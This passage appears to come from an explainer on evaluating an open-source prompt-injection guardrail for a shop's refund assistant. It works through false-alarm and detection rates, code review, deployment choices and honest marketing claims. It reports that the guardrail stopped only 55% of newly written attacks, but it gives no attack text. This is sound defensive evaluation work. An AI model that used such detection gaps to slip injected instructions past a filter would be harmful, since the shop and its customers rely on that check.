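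To check detection, the engineer runs 5,000 past requests through the guardrail. Suppose it flags 150, which take 75 minutes to read at half a minute each. Four look like attacks and 146 are harmless, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 2.9%. The makers' test on 200 harmless requests seemed to rule out a rate above 1.5%, but those requests were evidently easier than real ones. The engineer then writes 60 new attacks, and the guardrail stops 33, or 55%. With so few attacks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 67%, but even 67% is far below the 94% in the makers' test.

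The user can then spend the afternoon reading the code. In the experiment with 150 developers, fewer than half of those told to look for security problems found the logged password in 160 lines, so one person reading 3,000 lines will probably miss a lot. It makes sense to focus on a few questions, such as whether the tool contacts any outside server, executes text as code or lets messages through after an error, and an AI scanner can check the rest.

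Given these results, it would be reasonable to run the guardrail in isolation and only record its verdicts. It would also be reasonable to let it block messages to an assistant that has no tools and answers questions from public documents, because a missed attack there does little damage. For the refund assistant, it could be one of the defenses backing up the refund limit. At 10,000 requests a day, it would wrongly flag about 290 customers, so the shop might prefer to send flagged messages to its staff instead of blocking them. Reading those messages would take almost two and a half hours a day, which may be more work than the guardrail justifies.

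The shop shouldn't make the guardrail the only barrier between incoming email and payments, or give the guardrail the company's keys. The shop should be able to switch it off without breaking the assistant, because a project with two maintainers can end at any time. If the shop installs a new version, it has to repeat at least the comparison with the source and the run on past requests.

### What the project may fairly say about itself

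The makers can truthfully call their guardrail auditable, since anyone may read the code, but they can't call it audited. Some other common phrases are accurate but misleading.

| Phrase | Problem | Fairer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Community-audited" | Nobody is known to have audited it | "Open to audit. No outside audit so far." |
| "No known vulnerabilities" | It suggests that someone has looked | "No reports in six months. We don't know whether anyone has tried." |
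| "Stops 94% of attacks" | The makers chose the attacks | "Stopped 188 of 200 attacks that we chose, in version 0.6." |
| "Trusted by 400 developers" | A star doesn't mean that someone trusts or uses the tool | Leave it out |

The project may lose users by being this candid if a rival with no better evidence advertises 99% detection. But exact statements are easier to check, and the makers can help by publishing their test prompts and a list of attacks they know the guardrail misses. They can also state that the tool needs no keys and no internet connection, which a user can test by running it in a sealed container.

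The makers could also ask people to report attacks that failed, including the version tested, the methods used and the hours spent. If twenty people each spent four hours, the total would be 80 hours, about as much as the safetensors audit. Those hours would deserve less weight than the audit's, because strangers may exaggerate their hours and most will be less skilled than professional auditors, but they would still be better evidence than an empty list of reports.
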